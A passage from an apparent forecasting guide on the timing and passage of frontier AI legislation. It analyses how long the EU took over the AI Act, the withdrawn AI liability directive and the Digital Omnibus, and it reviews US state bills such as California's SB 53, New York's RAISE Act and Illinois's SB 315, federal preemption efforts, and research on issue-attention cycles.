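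A summit mention helped most in the first months, and its effect had worn off by about 30 months. After that, mentions were associated with slower adoption. A demand from national leaders for progress on a law that has been stuck for three years is therefore hardly a reason to raise a forecast.

*Policy complexity and legislative duration in the European Union* (Hurka and Haag, 2020) used finer measures of complexity than a count of recitals. For 889 proposals from 2009 to 2018, it measured each proposal's size (recitals, paragraphs and smaller units), how varied its wording was, and how many links it had to other provisions and laws. It then compared proposals near the top and bottom of each scale.

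The size of a proposal caused the clearest delay. Hurka and Haag's summary of *How policy complexity affects the duration of legislative negotiations in the EU* (2019) reports that the gap between large and small proposals was widest after about two years and then narrowed. The gap has to close as the large proposals finish, so this need not mean that size stops mattering. Legal links had a much smaller effect, which appeared later.

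Hurka and Haag also found that, after about two years, proposals in simple, repetitive language became harder to finish than those in varied language. They attributed this to clauses that empower the Commission to fill in details later. These clauses repeat the same phrases, and Parliament and governments tend to contest them. AI laws often need such clauses because technical thresholds go out of date.

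Kirpsza studied 599 controversial laws from 1999 to 2009. Urgent proposals and those negotiated before a European election passed faster. So did proposals in which the two sides traded concessions within a single text. Proposals took longer to pass when the sides traded concessions across several texts or when the lead negotiators were further apart ideologically. The data cover only laws that the EU both proposed and enacted in those years, so they leave out late proposals that passed more slowly. This may exaggerate the election effect.

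The best evidence on Parliament's role comes from the Lisbon Treaty, which in December 2009 gave Parliament equal power in some areas where the Council had only had to consult it. Häge's *The Efficiency of Legislative Decision-Making in the Council of the EU* compares proposals from before and after the change. Where Parliament gained equal power, the median time to the Council's first decision rose from 251 to 581 days. It barely changed where Parliament already had equal power, from 439 to 444 days, and fell from 389 to 370 days where the Council still only had to consult Parliament.

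Most of the increase came from agriculture. In policing and criminal justice, the median was 580 days before the treaty and 581 after. Häge thinks two changes may have cancelled each other out there, because the treaty also let the Council decide by qualified majority instead of unanimity. He could not separate the effects because there were so few cases in which only one rule changed.

### Where the AI Act's 58 months went

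About 21 months passed between the pledge and the proposal, 20 more before the Council had a position, and another six before Parliament had one. Trilogues then took six months, and the final votes and legal checks before enactment took five. The duration studies all measure from the proposal, so they leave out the first 21 months.

The Council took 594 days to reach its position on the AI Act. Häge counts such a position as a first decision, so the comparable figure is his median of 444 days for areas where Parliament had long had equal power. The extra five months are about what one would expect for a proposal with 85 articles that covered subjects from toys to policing.

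Parliament took 26 months. Its committees argued until December 2021 over which of them would lead, and members then proposed more than 3,000 amendments. Hurka and Haag's findings on size help explain the number of amendments, since a longer text gives members more to amend. None of the studies measures disputes over committee jurisdiction.

The best-known dispute, over general-purpose models, came last. ChatGPT had made these models famous since the Commission's proposal, and Parliament's June 2023 position added rules for them. In November the French, German and Italian governments proposed codes of conduct instead of binding rules. France and Germany had young AI companies that they hoped would compete with American ones. The three countries had about 47% of the EU's population, so they needed only one more government to block the Act.

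Negotiators settled the matter on 8 December after three days of talks. All developers of general-purpose models would have basic duties, and those whose models posed systemic risk would have heavier ones. The same deal covered police use of facial recognition, on which Parliament made concessions. Kirpsza links this kind of trade within a single text to faster passage.

The dispute could have blocked the rules for frontier models, but it added at most a few weeks to the 37 months. Negotiators reached a deal two months before the February cut-off. If the dispute had lasted into spring, the next Parliament would have had to resolve it. Parliament approved the Act in March 2024 and the Council approved it in May. Their presidents signed it on 13 June, its official date, almost 38 months after the proposal.

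The studies therefore explain the middle of the process reasonably well and suggest why the final deal came when it did. They miss the preparation, which took longer than any other stage and will matter most for the next EU pledge.

### The proposal that the Commission withdrew

The AI liability directive, proposed in September 2022, would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. It placed no testing or reporting duties on model developers, so it was not a frontier AI law, but it came from the same Commission as the AI Act and relied on the same definitions.

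European Parliament's *AI liability directive* reports that Parliament suspended its discussions of the directive until the AI Act was finished. This tied the directive to a slower law, and Kirpsza found that such links prolong negotiations. Work resumed under a new Parliament in the summer of 2024. By February 2025, more than 28 months after the proposal, neither Parliament nor the Council had adopted a position. The lead member hoped Parliament would hold the final vote on its position a year later.

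On 11 February the Commission listed the directive for withdrawal, saying it foresaw no agreement. EAPIL's *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025) reports that the formal notice did not appear until 6 October. A forecasting question on whether the directive would be withdrawn by the end of June 2025 would therefore have resolved "no", although the Commission had already given up on it.

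On the day of the announcement, US Vice President JD Vance criticised European AI regulation at a summit in Paris, and many people connected the two. The speech can hardly have changed a work programme that the Commission published the same day, though earlier American pressure may have played a part. Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) argues that the directive's prospects were already poor. The directive's key terms were vague, and it left basic questions about fault to national law. EU governments had long struggled to agree on common rules for compensation. They had also just revised another directive to make software producers liable for defective products, which made this one less urgent.

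The withdrawal was one of 32 that the Commission made at once, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission officially withdraws 32 legislative proposals* (2025). Parliament or the Council could have challenged it in court, but Verfassungsblog expected judges to uphold a withdrawal that the Commission had properly justified. A proposal therefore needs the Commission's continued support as well as enough votes.

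A forecaster in late 2024 had reason to estimate a chance of passage well below the 89% base rate, because the proposal was a directive, had been pending for two years, and had no position from either Parliament or the Council. The Council had reached a position on the AI Act after 20 months.

### The law that passed in under eight months

The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025, many of the technical standards that companies needed were unfinished, and some of the national authorities that would enforce the rules were not fully set up. On 19 November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing the duties as part of the Digital Omnibus.

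| Step | AI Act | AI liability directive | Digital Omnibus on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | April 2021 | September 2022 | 19 November 2025 |
| Council position | December 2022 | None | 13 March 2026 |
| Parliament position | June 2023 | None | 26 March 2026 |
| Trilogue deal | December 2023 | None | May 2026 |
| Final Council vote | May 2024 | None; withdrawn October 2025 | 29 June 2026 |
| Signature | 13 June 2024 | None | 8 July 2026 |

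Parliament backed its opening position by 569 votes to 45. According to Conventus Law (2026), Parliament and the Council had accepted the same new dates before the trilogue began. Talks still collapsed on 28 April after 12 hours (Reuters, *EU countries, lawmakers fail to reach deal on watered-down AI rules*, 2026). Negotiators disagreed about how the AI Act should fit with existing safety law for products that contain AI.

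IAPP's *EU AI Act reform talks stall as key compliance deadline looms* (2026) reported that, without a deal, some companies might still have to comply by the original August date. Negotiators reached a deal within about ten days. Parliament approved it on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on the second-to-last day of Cyprus's presidency. The law was signed 231 days after it was proposed, little more than a third of the average time. It took effect on 27 July, six days before the deadline.

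The final text of the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) moves the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment software, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, to 2 August 2028. It also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and gives the Commission's AI Office more power.

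### Why a delay passes faster than a duty

The two laws differed most in what would happen if negotiations failed. Without an AI Act, companies would have gone on as before, which suited the Act's opponents, so they could wait, as defenders of existing policy could in Baumgartner's study of lobbying in Washington. Without the omnibus, duties that neither institution thought workable would have started on a fixed date. Supporters of the original rules could have blocked the omnibus, but they would have had to defend the resulting confusion.

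A postponement also gives legislators less to argue about. It changes a publicly known date, and the companies that would have to pay to comply want it to pass. Legislators did not have to decide again which systems are high-risk. The talks broke down when legislators reopened a substantive question, how to treat machinery and other products.

The omnibus only amended an existing law, but that is a weaker explanation for its speed. Bressanelli and colleagues found no clear difference in speed between new laws and amendments, and two other parts of the same Commission package, including changes to data protection law, were still under negotiation in June 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains that legislators separated the AI part and fast-tracked it to beat the August deadline. If they had kept the package together, it would probably have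 missed the deadline.

Low political conflict can outweigh complexity. Hobmaier found in a 2023 master's thesis that highly complex EU proposals with low conflict were more likely to have passed after a given time than simple ones with high conflict. The omnibus was technical and hard to read, but its main point was settled before the trilogue. The ban on non-consensual sexual images also gave members of Parliament something to support in a law that otherwise eased the rules.

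Other EU postponements have passed even faster. In February 2025 the Commission proposed delaying rules on companies' sustainability reporting and supply chains, and the Council gave final approval in April. A one-year delay to the EU's deforestation law took less than three months in late 2024, while the law itself had taken about 18 months. These cases may make postponements look easier to pass than they are, because the Commission is unlikely to propose one unless it expects support. Still, a forecaster should give much better odds to a law that delays AI duties than to one that creates them, particularly when a start date is close and preparations are behind schedule.

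### When the duties apply

Enacting the AI Act did not settle when its rules would apply. The rules for general-purpose models, which make it a frontier AI law, applied from 2 August 2025, 14 months after the final Council vote. The Commission's power to fine the developers of these models began a year later. The omnibus did not change either date.

The rules for high-risk systems needed much more preparation than those for general-purpose models. Standards bodies had to write the technical detail, and each of the 27 countries had to set up authorities to enforce the rules. The rules for general-purpose models needed only one regulator, the AI Office, and a voluntary code of practice, which the Commission published three weeks before the duties began. Before forecasting a start date, it helps to list the work others must finish first and check whether it is on schedule.

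Under the new timetable, the stand-alone high-risk rules will start to apply 42 months after enactment, which is longer than Parliament and the Council took to negotiate the whole Act. Unless legislators move the date again, the rules will cover recruitment software more than eight years after von der Leyen's pledge.

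## Read the timetable in US states

Utah's legislature has 45 days to pass a bill, while an EU proposal can wait for years and still become law. The 2026 session ran from 20 January to 6 March, and every bill that had not passed by then failed.

The length of legislative sessions varies by state. Nebraska's legislature meets for 60 working days in even-numbered years and 90 in odd ones. The legislatures of Texas, Montana, Nevada and North Dakota meet only in odd-numbered years unless the governor calls a special session, so the chance of a frontier AI law in Texas in 2026 was close to zero regardless of public opinion. California, New York, Illinois, Massachusetts and Michigan have nearly full-time legislatures, and a bill introduced in the first year of their two-year sessions carries over to the second.

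### Deadlines inside the session

Most states also set dates by which a bill must leave committee and pass its first chamber. A bill that misses one is usually finished for the year, even if the session has months to run. Illinois had several frontier AI bills in 2026. One of them missed a House deadline in late March and went back to the Rules Committee (Illinois General Assembly, *HB4705*, 2026). A forecaster could have cut that bill's chance of passing to a few percent the same day. The chance that Illinois would pass any frontier AI law had hardly changed, because SB 315 was still pending in the Senate.

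California also screens bills by cost. The appropriations committee in each chamber puts any bill above a fairly low cost (in the Assembly, $150,000 a year) on its "suspense file". In May and again in August, each committee goes through its whole file in one hearing, and the chair reads out which bills will go forward. Nobody debates the bills, and no member has to vote in public against one that is held back. Usually between a quarter and a third of the bills on the file are held back. If a bill must get through the file in both chambers and has a 30% chance of dying each time, it has a 49% chance (0.7 × 0.7) of surviving both.

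Committees also use the file to rewrite bills. SB 1047 came out of the Assembly's file in August 2024 without its proposed state agency, and with less power for the attorney general to sue a company before harm occurred. A bill that needs a new regulator is more vulnerable to this cost test than one that makes companies publish documents, which costs the state very little.

### Governors' signing windows

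States differ on whether a bill becomes law if the governor doesn't act on it. In California, it does. The governor there normally has 12 days to act, but most contested bills arrive in the last days of the session, and the deadline for those is 30 September in even-numbered years and about two weeks later in odd-numbered years. Governors use most of the time they have. *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) lists AI bills that Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, the last possible day.

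Newsom vetoed about 16% of the bills that reached him in 2024 and 13% in 2025, and the legislature has not overridden a governor's veto since 1979. A California bill that has passed both chambers therefore starts with roughly an 85% chance of becoming law, and a forecaster needs a specific reason to go lower. Forecasters had one for SB 1047, because Newsom said publicly twelve days before vetoing it that he worried about its chilling effect on the industry.

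The Illinois legislature has 30 days to send a bill to the governor, who then has 60 days to act. A bill that passes at the end of May could wait until the end of August.

New York's timetable is unusual. Once the legislature has adjourned for the year, the governor has 30 days to decide on a bill, but the 30 days start only when the legislature delivers it, and legislative leaders spread deliveries over the rest of the year. If the governor doesn't sign within the 30 days, the bill dies. Most of the wait is spent negotiating. The governor's staff tell the sponsors what they want changed, the governor signs the original bill before the end of December, and the legislature passes the agreed changes in the new year as a second law, called a "chapter amendment". The law firm Steptoe (2026) lists the RAISE Act and its amending act as two separate New York laws.

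This practice makes a signature in New York more likely than a reader of the bill might think, because a governor who dislikes the text doesn't have to either accept it as written or veto it. It also means the text she signs may never apply. A forecaster would have been right to give the RAISE Act a good chance of becoming law and to predict that its strictest duties would never bind anyone.

Governors sometimes stop a bill by threatening to veto it before it passes. Connecticut's state senate passed an AI bill in 2024 and again in 2025, and both times the House declined to take it up after Governor Ned Lamont threatened a veto, according to LexBlog (2026). Neither bill would appear in a count of vetoes. The sponsor, James Maroney, returned in 2026 with a narrower bill, SB 5, and Lamont signed it in May. SB 5 is not a frontier AI law in the sense used here, because its provisions on frontier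 AI protect whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 5 in Five* explains, and leave out testing, disclosure and incident reporting.

### The four bills that reached a governor

| | SB 1047 (California) | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | February 2024 | January 2025 | March 2025 | 2025–26 session |
| First chamber's vote | May 2024 | May 2025 | June 2025 | May 2026 |
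| Final vote | August 2024 | September 2025 | June 2025 | May 2026 |
| Governor's decision | Veto, September 2024 | Signature, September 2025 | Signature, December 2025 | Signature, July 2026 |
| Months from introduction to final vote | 7 | 8 | 3 | At most 17 |
| Months with the governor or awaiting delivery | 1 | Under 1 | 6 | Just over 1 |

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most powerful models to test them for dangerous abilities, be able to shut them down promptly, and hire outside auditors every year (Moses 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). It would also have exposed companies to lawsuits if they failed to take reasonable care and a catastrophe followed. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

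In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how people would use them. He argued it could give the public false confidence while smaller, specialised models caused harm. On the same day he announced that he would work with three experts: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment. Their working group published a draft report in March 2025 and the final version that June.

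The group recommended what it called "trust but verify", in which companies would design and disclose their own safety practices and public bodies would get enough information to check them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) traces SB 53 to the group's report and credits the law with inspiring the frameworks in New York and Illinois. Cuéllar co-wrote the paper, so this is partly a participant's account, but the timing supports the link between the report and SB 53. Wiener rewrote the bill in July 2025, about three weeks after the final report. Until then it had dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster.

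SB 53 kept SB 1047's duties to publish a safety plan and report serious incidents, but lengthened the reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days. It dropped SB 1047's shutdown requirement and liability rules, and late amendments removed a duty to hire auditors. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Anthropic endorsed the bill in September, days before the final vote, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 became law less than nine months after it was introduced, but almost 20 months after SB 1047 was introduced.

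New York's bill was stricter when it passed. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, which no California law did. It also allowed fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. In the autumn, Governor Kathy Hochul's office pressed for text much closer to California's, and the agreed amendments removed the release ban and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. The sponsors kept a faster deadline for reporting incidents, 72 hours instead of California's 15 days.

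Accounts differ on whether New York requires an audit. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) reports that the legislature passed an audit requirement and that negotiators then removed it under heavy industry influence. *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026) describes a single audit when a developer first becomes large enough to fall under the law. Either way, New York does not require an annual audit, as Illinois does.

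Illinois was the first state to add a substantial duty to California's model. The trade group TechNet complained in committee on 20 May 2026 that auditors would make subjective judgements without national standards to guide them. The Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 two days later, and the House passed it unanimously. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress also opposed it. OpenAI and Anthropic supported it, and Anthropic sent representatives to the signing.

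The audit is easier to accept than it sounds because the auditor checks only whether the company has followed its own safety plan, not whether the plan is good. Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, pointed out that a company could follow a weak plan perfectly and still release something risky. The audit requirement also doesn't start until 2028.

OpenAI's position had changed the most. It opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing in part that rules for frontier models belonged in Washington. By April 2026 its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, was telling Illinois senators that the company still preferred a federal law but saw a role for Illinois, California and New York in developing aligned rules. The Illinois bill was also milder than SB 1047, which accounts for part of the change.

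### Bills that did not pass

Studying only California, New York and Illinois would make almost any feature they share look like a cause of success. A list from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, is a better sample because IAPP compiled it before anyone knew the results. Early in the 2026 session, it named six states that were following California and New York with frontier AI bills: Illinois, Massachusetts, Michigan, Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. By October, only Illinois had enacted one.

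One in six is 17%, close to the 14% estimated earlier for state bills on private companies' use of AI. The 95% confidence interval for the 17% runs from under 1% to 64%, so the match means little on its own. The sample is hard to enlarge because frontier and foundation models accounted for only 2.9% of the state AI bills that the Future of Privacy Forum sorted by subject in 2025.

#### Utah

HB 286, by the Republican representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, and companies with chatbots that children use to publish child protection plans. Fiefia was responding to the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian whose family says ChatGPT encouraged his suicide. A House committee approved the bill 8–0 on 27 January, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

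On 12 February the White House sent a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), which calls HB 286 "an unfixable bill" and gives no reasons. The bill never got a floor vote. It went back to the House Rules Committee on 3 March, according to the Better Utah Institute's bill tracker, and the session ended three days later.

The dates cast doubt on most coverage, which blamed the memo. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reports that the bill had been stuck since the beginning of February, a week or so before the memo. Federal officials may have called earlier, or the House may have had its own doubts. Either way, the session lasted only 45 days, so opponents could stop the bill by keeping it off the floor for four weeks, without persuading anyone to vote no.

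#### Nebraska

Senator Tanya Storer's LB 1083 also combined frontier duties with child safety. It looked strong on most of the signals forecasters use. Storer is a Republican in a legislature with a Republican majority, the state attorney general's office testified in favour, and nobody testified against. Each Nebraska senator may name one priority bill a year, and Storer chose this one.

In March the banking committee voted 7 to 0 to advance the bill, but it first replaced the entire text. The new text came from another senator's bill on chatbots with human-like features, according to the Nebraska Legislature's *Committee Statement LB1083* (2026). The change left almost no chance of a frontier AI law, but a forecaster who saw only the vote would have raised the odds. The rewritten bill died on 17 April, according to LegiScan's *NE LB1083* (2026). Three days earlier the governor had signed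 a separate chatbot law, which had passed as part of a bill on farm data.

#### Tennessee

Tennessee's bill had House and Senate versions. On 7 April its Senate sponsor, Republican Ken Yager, told a committee that the bill "was amended at the suggestion of the White House" after a phone call that morning. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) quotes him as saying the bill now covered only chatbots and did not regulate a company just for being a frontier developer. A week later, StateScoop's *AI safety bill advancing in Tennessee was narrowed after White House feedback* (2026) still described duties on developers with revenue above $500 million, so it is unclear how much the amendments removed.

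The Senate sent its version back to committee on 15 April. The next day the House passed its own by 94 votes to 0, according to LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026). Both chambers have to pass the same bill, and the Senate never voted on either version. Passage by a first chamber ranks at the top of the list of signals drawn up earlier, but anyone who had also checked the Senate version would have seen the trouble a day before the House vote.

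#### Massachusetts and Michigan

Massachusetts has a Democratic governor and large Democratic majorities, and its S 2630 reproduced California's text. A committee sent the bill to Senate Ways and Means in October 2025, where it stayed. Frontier AI provisions reappeared in July 2026 in the Senate's version of a large economic development bill. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Senate No. 3224* (2026), an amendment to that bill, shows them in section 106. The provisions had also expanded. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill* describes a proposal that would make developers hire independent evaluators every four months, with Anthropic and other large technology companies on opposing sides. The state had not enacted it by October 2026, though the session formally lasts until January 2027.

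Michigan's HB 4668 had a Republican sponsor, Sarah Lightner, and support from both parties. The House Judiciary Committee approved it in September 2025. House leaders have since moved it between committees, and in March 2026 it returned to one that had already had it, according to LegiList's *HB 4668* (2025). A bill that changes committee three times without a floor vote has stalled. Republicans control the Michigan House and Democrats the Senate, so the bill would have needed active help from leaders in both chambers.

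### Three explanations for who succeeded

| Bill | Duties compared with SB 53 | Copied from earlier states | Party in control | Result by October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Broader | No | Democratic | Vetoed |
| California SB 53 | The model for later bills | Partly, from SB 1047 | Democratic | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | Broader when passed, similar after amendment | Mostly after amendment | Democratic | Enacted |
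| Illinois SB 315 | Broader (annual audits) | Yes | Democratic | Enacted |
| Massachusetts S 2630 | Similar, later broader | Yes | Democratic | Pending |
| Michigan HB 4668 | Broader (audits) | Partly | Split | In committee |
| Utah HB 286 | Similar, plus child safety | Yes | Republican | Died |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Similar, plus child safety | Yes | Republican | Gutted, then died |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Similar, plus child safety | Yes | Republican | Passed the House, then died |

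The best single piece of evidence that narrower duties help a bill pass is the comparison between SB 1047 and SB 53. Both had the same author, majority and governor, but only SB 53, the narrower bill, became law. However, SB 53 came a year later, and by then Newsom's own experts had written a report he could cite. New York provides further evidence, since Hochul signed its bill only after the sponsors agreed to cut it back.

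The explanation fits poorly outside those two states. Illinois went further than SB 53 and had an easier time than California. The bills in Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee required about as much as SB 53 and failed, even after legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee narrowed theirs further. Narrowing a bill seems to help when the person who can stop it objects to its cost or reach, but it does little when that person objects to the state legislating at all.

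Copying explains the content of the bills much better than whether they pass. Utah's bill had the same $500 million revenue threshold as California's and the same deadlines for reporting incidents, 15 days normally and 24 hours for emergencies. The same few advocates promoted the text in several states. Andrew Doris of the Secure AI Project testified for the Nebraska bill and briefed a state advisory council in Tennessee, while his colleague Wisor worked on the Illinois one. Two bills in Illinois had the same title as Tennessee's, the Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act. These advocates fit Kingdon's idea of policy entrepreneurs, but there are limits to what they can do with a ready text.

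A law copied from another state adds little to companies' compliance costs, which helps to explain why OpenAI and Anthropic came to support the Illinois bill. But each new copy may also be less worth passing. Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states with laws have about 20% of the US population but 40% of the country's AI market. Developers already have to publish their safety plans in those states, and people in any state can read them. A fourth state that copied SB 53 word for word would gain little beyond the right to receive incident reports and impose fines. That may be one reason why Massachusetts added evaluations.

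Party control best fits the pattern of enactments. The sample has eight states, counting SB 53 as California's bill. Democrats fully controlled four of them, and all three enactments came from those four. If party control made no difference, the chance of that would be 4/8 × 3/7 × 2/6, or about 7%. This falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, as did the similar result that Parinandi and colleagues found for earlier AI laws.

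It has to be Democratic control, though, because seven of the eight states had unified control by one party or the other, including Utah, Tennessee and (in practice) Nebraska, whose legislature is officially nonpartisan. It is also hard to say how much of the difference comes from Democrats wanting these laws and how much from Republicans having a president of their own party who did not want them. Republican legislators voted for the bills in every recorded committee or floor vote.

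Florida had a similar fight inside one party, though its bills did not concern frontier models. Governor Ron DeSantis wanted AI legislation and the Senate was willing, but the House speaker, Danny Perez, preferred to leave the matter to Washington. Brad Carson, whose group Americans for Responsible Innovation campaigns for AI rules, told Bloomberg Government that such bills fail when "people who occupy a choke point" lose their nerve. Carson has a stake in the issue, but his description fits Utah and Tennessee well, and it agrees with Cox's argument that a few office-holders decide what gets a vote in a legislature.

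### How AI policy became partisan

Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, asked why early state AI laws so often had support from both parties and why that might not last. They emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and got answers from 129 offices in 44 states, a response rate of about 2%. They also examined how legislatures in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed AI laws between 2019 and 2022.

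Jacobson and colleagues identify four things that can turn a new issue into a partisan one. The first is how people define the problem, since "AI discriminates" and "AI endangers children" appeal to different voters. The second is the tools a bill uses, since task forces divide legislators less than fines do. The third is which groups support and oppose the bill, and the fourth is which established policy area it ends up in. A sponsor can choose among policy areas, which they call "subsystem shopping." For example, a bill on algorithms in insurance might go further as an insurance bill than as a civil rights bill.

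Early on, sponsors had many options because legislators had few fixed views about AI and academics with no party affiliation were influential in hearings. Those options narrowed as lobbying became better organised and AI became tied to subjects the parties already fought over. Jacobson and colleagues studied only bills that became law, so their cases show how sponsors maintained agreement but can't show which of the four triggers kills a bill. All of the cases also predate ChatGPT.

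The Republican bills of 2026 are a good test of subsystem shopping. Their sponsors attached frontier AI duties to child safety, an area where Republican legislators were keen to act and which the White House had said states could still regulate. This helped the bills get through committee and won them their unanimous votes. But the two halves of each bill were easy to separate, which gave opponents an obvious place to cut. In Nebraska and Tennessee, amendments kept the chatbot half but removed some or all of the frontier half.

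Legislators' votes on frontier AI also divide less along party lines than Parinandi's roll calls suggest. In Illinois only five senators, all Republicans, voted against SB 315. Republican state legislators mostly disagree with the White House on this subject. Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026) reports that more than 50 of them, from 22 states, signed a letter in March 2026 asking the president to ease off. Party influences legislators here mainly through loyalty to a president, which could weaken or disappear when the office changes hands in January 2029.

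### The federal threat to override state laws

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a preemption clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate tied the clause to broadband funding, then voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove it. Republican leaders tried to add preemption to the annual defence bill that autumn but gave up in early December.

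President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered onerous, and agencies to consider withholding some funds. Only Congress, a court, or a federal regulation authorized by statute can cancel a state law, so the order could not do so itself. It asked for a federal framework that would preempt state laws, with an exception for child safety, and the White House published its outline in March 2026. The trade group NetChoice opposed the Tennessee bill by quoting the outline's position that states should not regulate AI development.

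The administration had far more influence over Republican legislators with bills still in progress than over California and New York. Those two states looked like the first targets because, as Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026) pointed out, the order was aimed at laws already on the books. But a lawsuit against California would take years, while the administration could press legislators in Nashville by phone in a morning.

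By December 2026 the main proposals in Congress had moved away from preemption. *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in the publication Transformer, compares three. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for some of the harm their models do.

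Leaving state laws alone makes these proposals harder to pass. Developers want a single national rule more than anything else from Washington, and the White House has asked for one. A bill without it would give companies a federal regulator on top of three state ones. If a version does pass, it is more likely to be one whose sponsors accepted preemption of state laws in exchange for real federal duties, so a forecaster should watch for that amendment. None of the three proposals can become law in this Congress unless it passes by 3 January.

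### Whether the threat delayed or hastened state laws

The argument that federal efforts to block state AI laws hastened their passage rests on timing. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, while the ten-year ban was in front of the Senate. Wiener rewrote SB 53 eight days after the Senate removed the ban. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the executive order. When Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, its Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, said that Illinois was "not willing to wait for Congress to act".

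Each of those dates has a more ordinary explanation. New York's session was ending in June, and Hochul had to act by the end of the year in any case. California's bills had to clear their policy committees by mid-July, and Newsom's experts had only just reported. Illinois passes most of its major bills in the last two weeks of May. Edly-Allen was complaining about Congress doing nothing, which would have been a reason to legislate even without a threat of preemption. So the Democratic states enacted their laws about when their calendars would have led them to anyway.

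The threat may have changed what those laws contained. As long as a federal ban looked possible, companies had good reason to oppose every state bill and wait. After the Senate vote, matching state laws became their next best option, and Niedermeyer came close to saying so when giving evidence in Illinois. That would help explain OpenAI's support in 2026 and why New York's text moved towards California's. But nobody has direct evidence of the companies' reasoning, and Hochul had her own reasons for wanting a milder law.

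The pressure did delay bills in Republican states, though the evidence is clearer in Tennessee, where the sponsor described the phone call himself, than in Utah, where the bill had already stalled. The delay is at least a year. Fiefia plans to bring back a revised bill in the session that opens in January 2027, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*, and the Nebraska and Tennessee bills would also have to start again then. For a Republican state in 2027, a public White House statement on the particular bill is a better predictor than any committee vote. Without one, the chance of passage is probably lower than the one-in-six rate.

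California's next session opens on 7 December 2026, and Xavier Becerra replaces Newsom in January, so Newsom's veto record will be of little use in forecasting that session's bills. An ordinary bill from the session would probably reach Becerra in September 2027 and take effect in January 2028. Moses points out that an urgency clause would let a law take effect immediately but needs two-thirds of both chambers. Democrats held more than two-thirds in the outgoing legislature, so a faster law is possible if hardly any of them object.

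## Estimate the effect of a surge in attention: other policy fields

A forecaster can use session dates and committee deadlines to estimate the normal chance that a bill will move in a given month. A salience shock, a sudden rise in attention after a disaster or a disclosure, can raise that chance for a while. The size and duration of the increase are hard to judge while the event is still in the news. Fields such as gun control and disaster planning have had many shocks, so researchers could measure what followed.

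### How long attention lasts

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first, experts worry about a problem that the public ignores. Then a dramatic event alarms people, who assume that the government can fix the problem quickly. They gradually learn what a solution would cost and who benefits from the present arrangements. Drivers dislike smog, for example, but also cause much of it. Some people then become discouraged or bored, and a newer problem draws attention away. After that, the old problem gets only occasional bursts of attention.

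Downs thought that a problem gets more attention on average after the cycle than before it, because the agencies and programmes that governments create at the peak usually continue. He expected only some issues to follow this cycle, most likely those that hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit many other people, and are not exciting in themselves.

In *After Disaster*, the political scientist Thomas Birkland studied focusing events, his term for sudden, harmful events that make the public and officials pay attention to a problem at about the same time. He compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, and concluded that different disasters lead to different politics. An oil spill gives campaigners a culprit and pictures of dying birds, while a hurricane leaves victims but nobody to blame, and few groups campaign about hurricanes between storms.

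Downs and Birkland disagree about how long a shock lasts because they looked at different people. Downs described the general public, which eventually gets bored with most subjects. Birkland focused on legislators and organised groups, who can keep using an event long after television has stopped covering it. On his account, a shock's duration depends on who is there to use it.

*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested whether government loses interest as the public does. It counted 2,071 times the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation between 1933 and 1982. Most policy fields had a clear peak decade for these changes, which came during or just after the period when public concern was highest. In the five fields the paper highlighted, activity averaged 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

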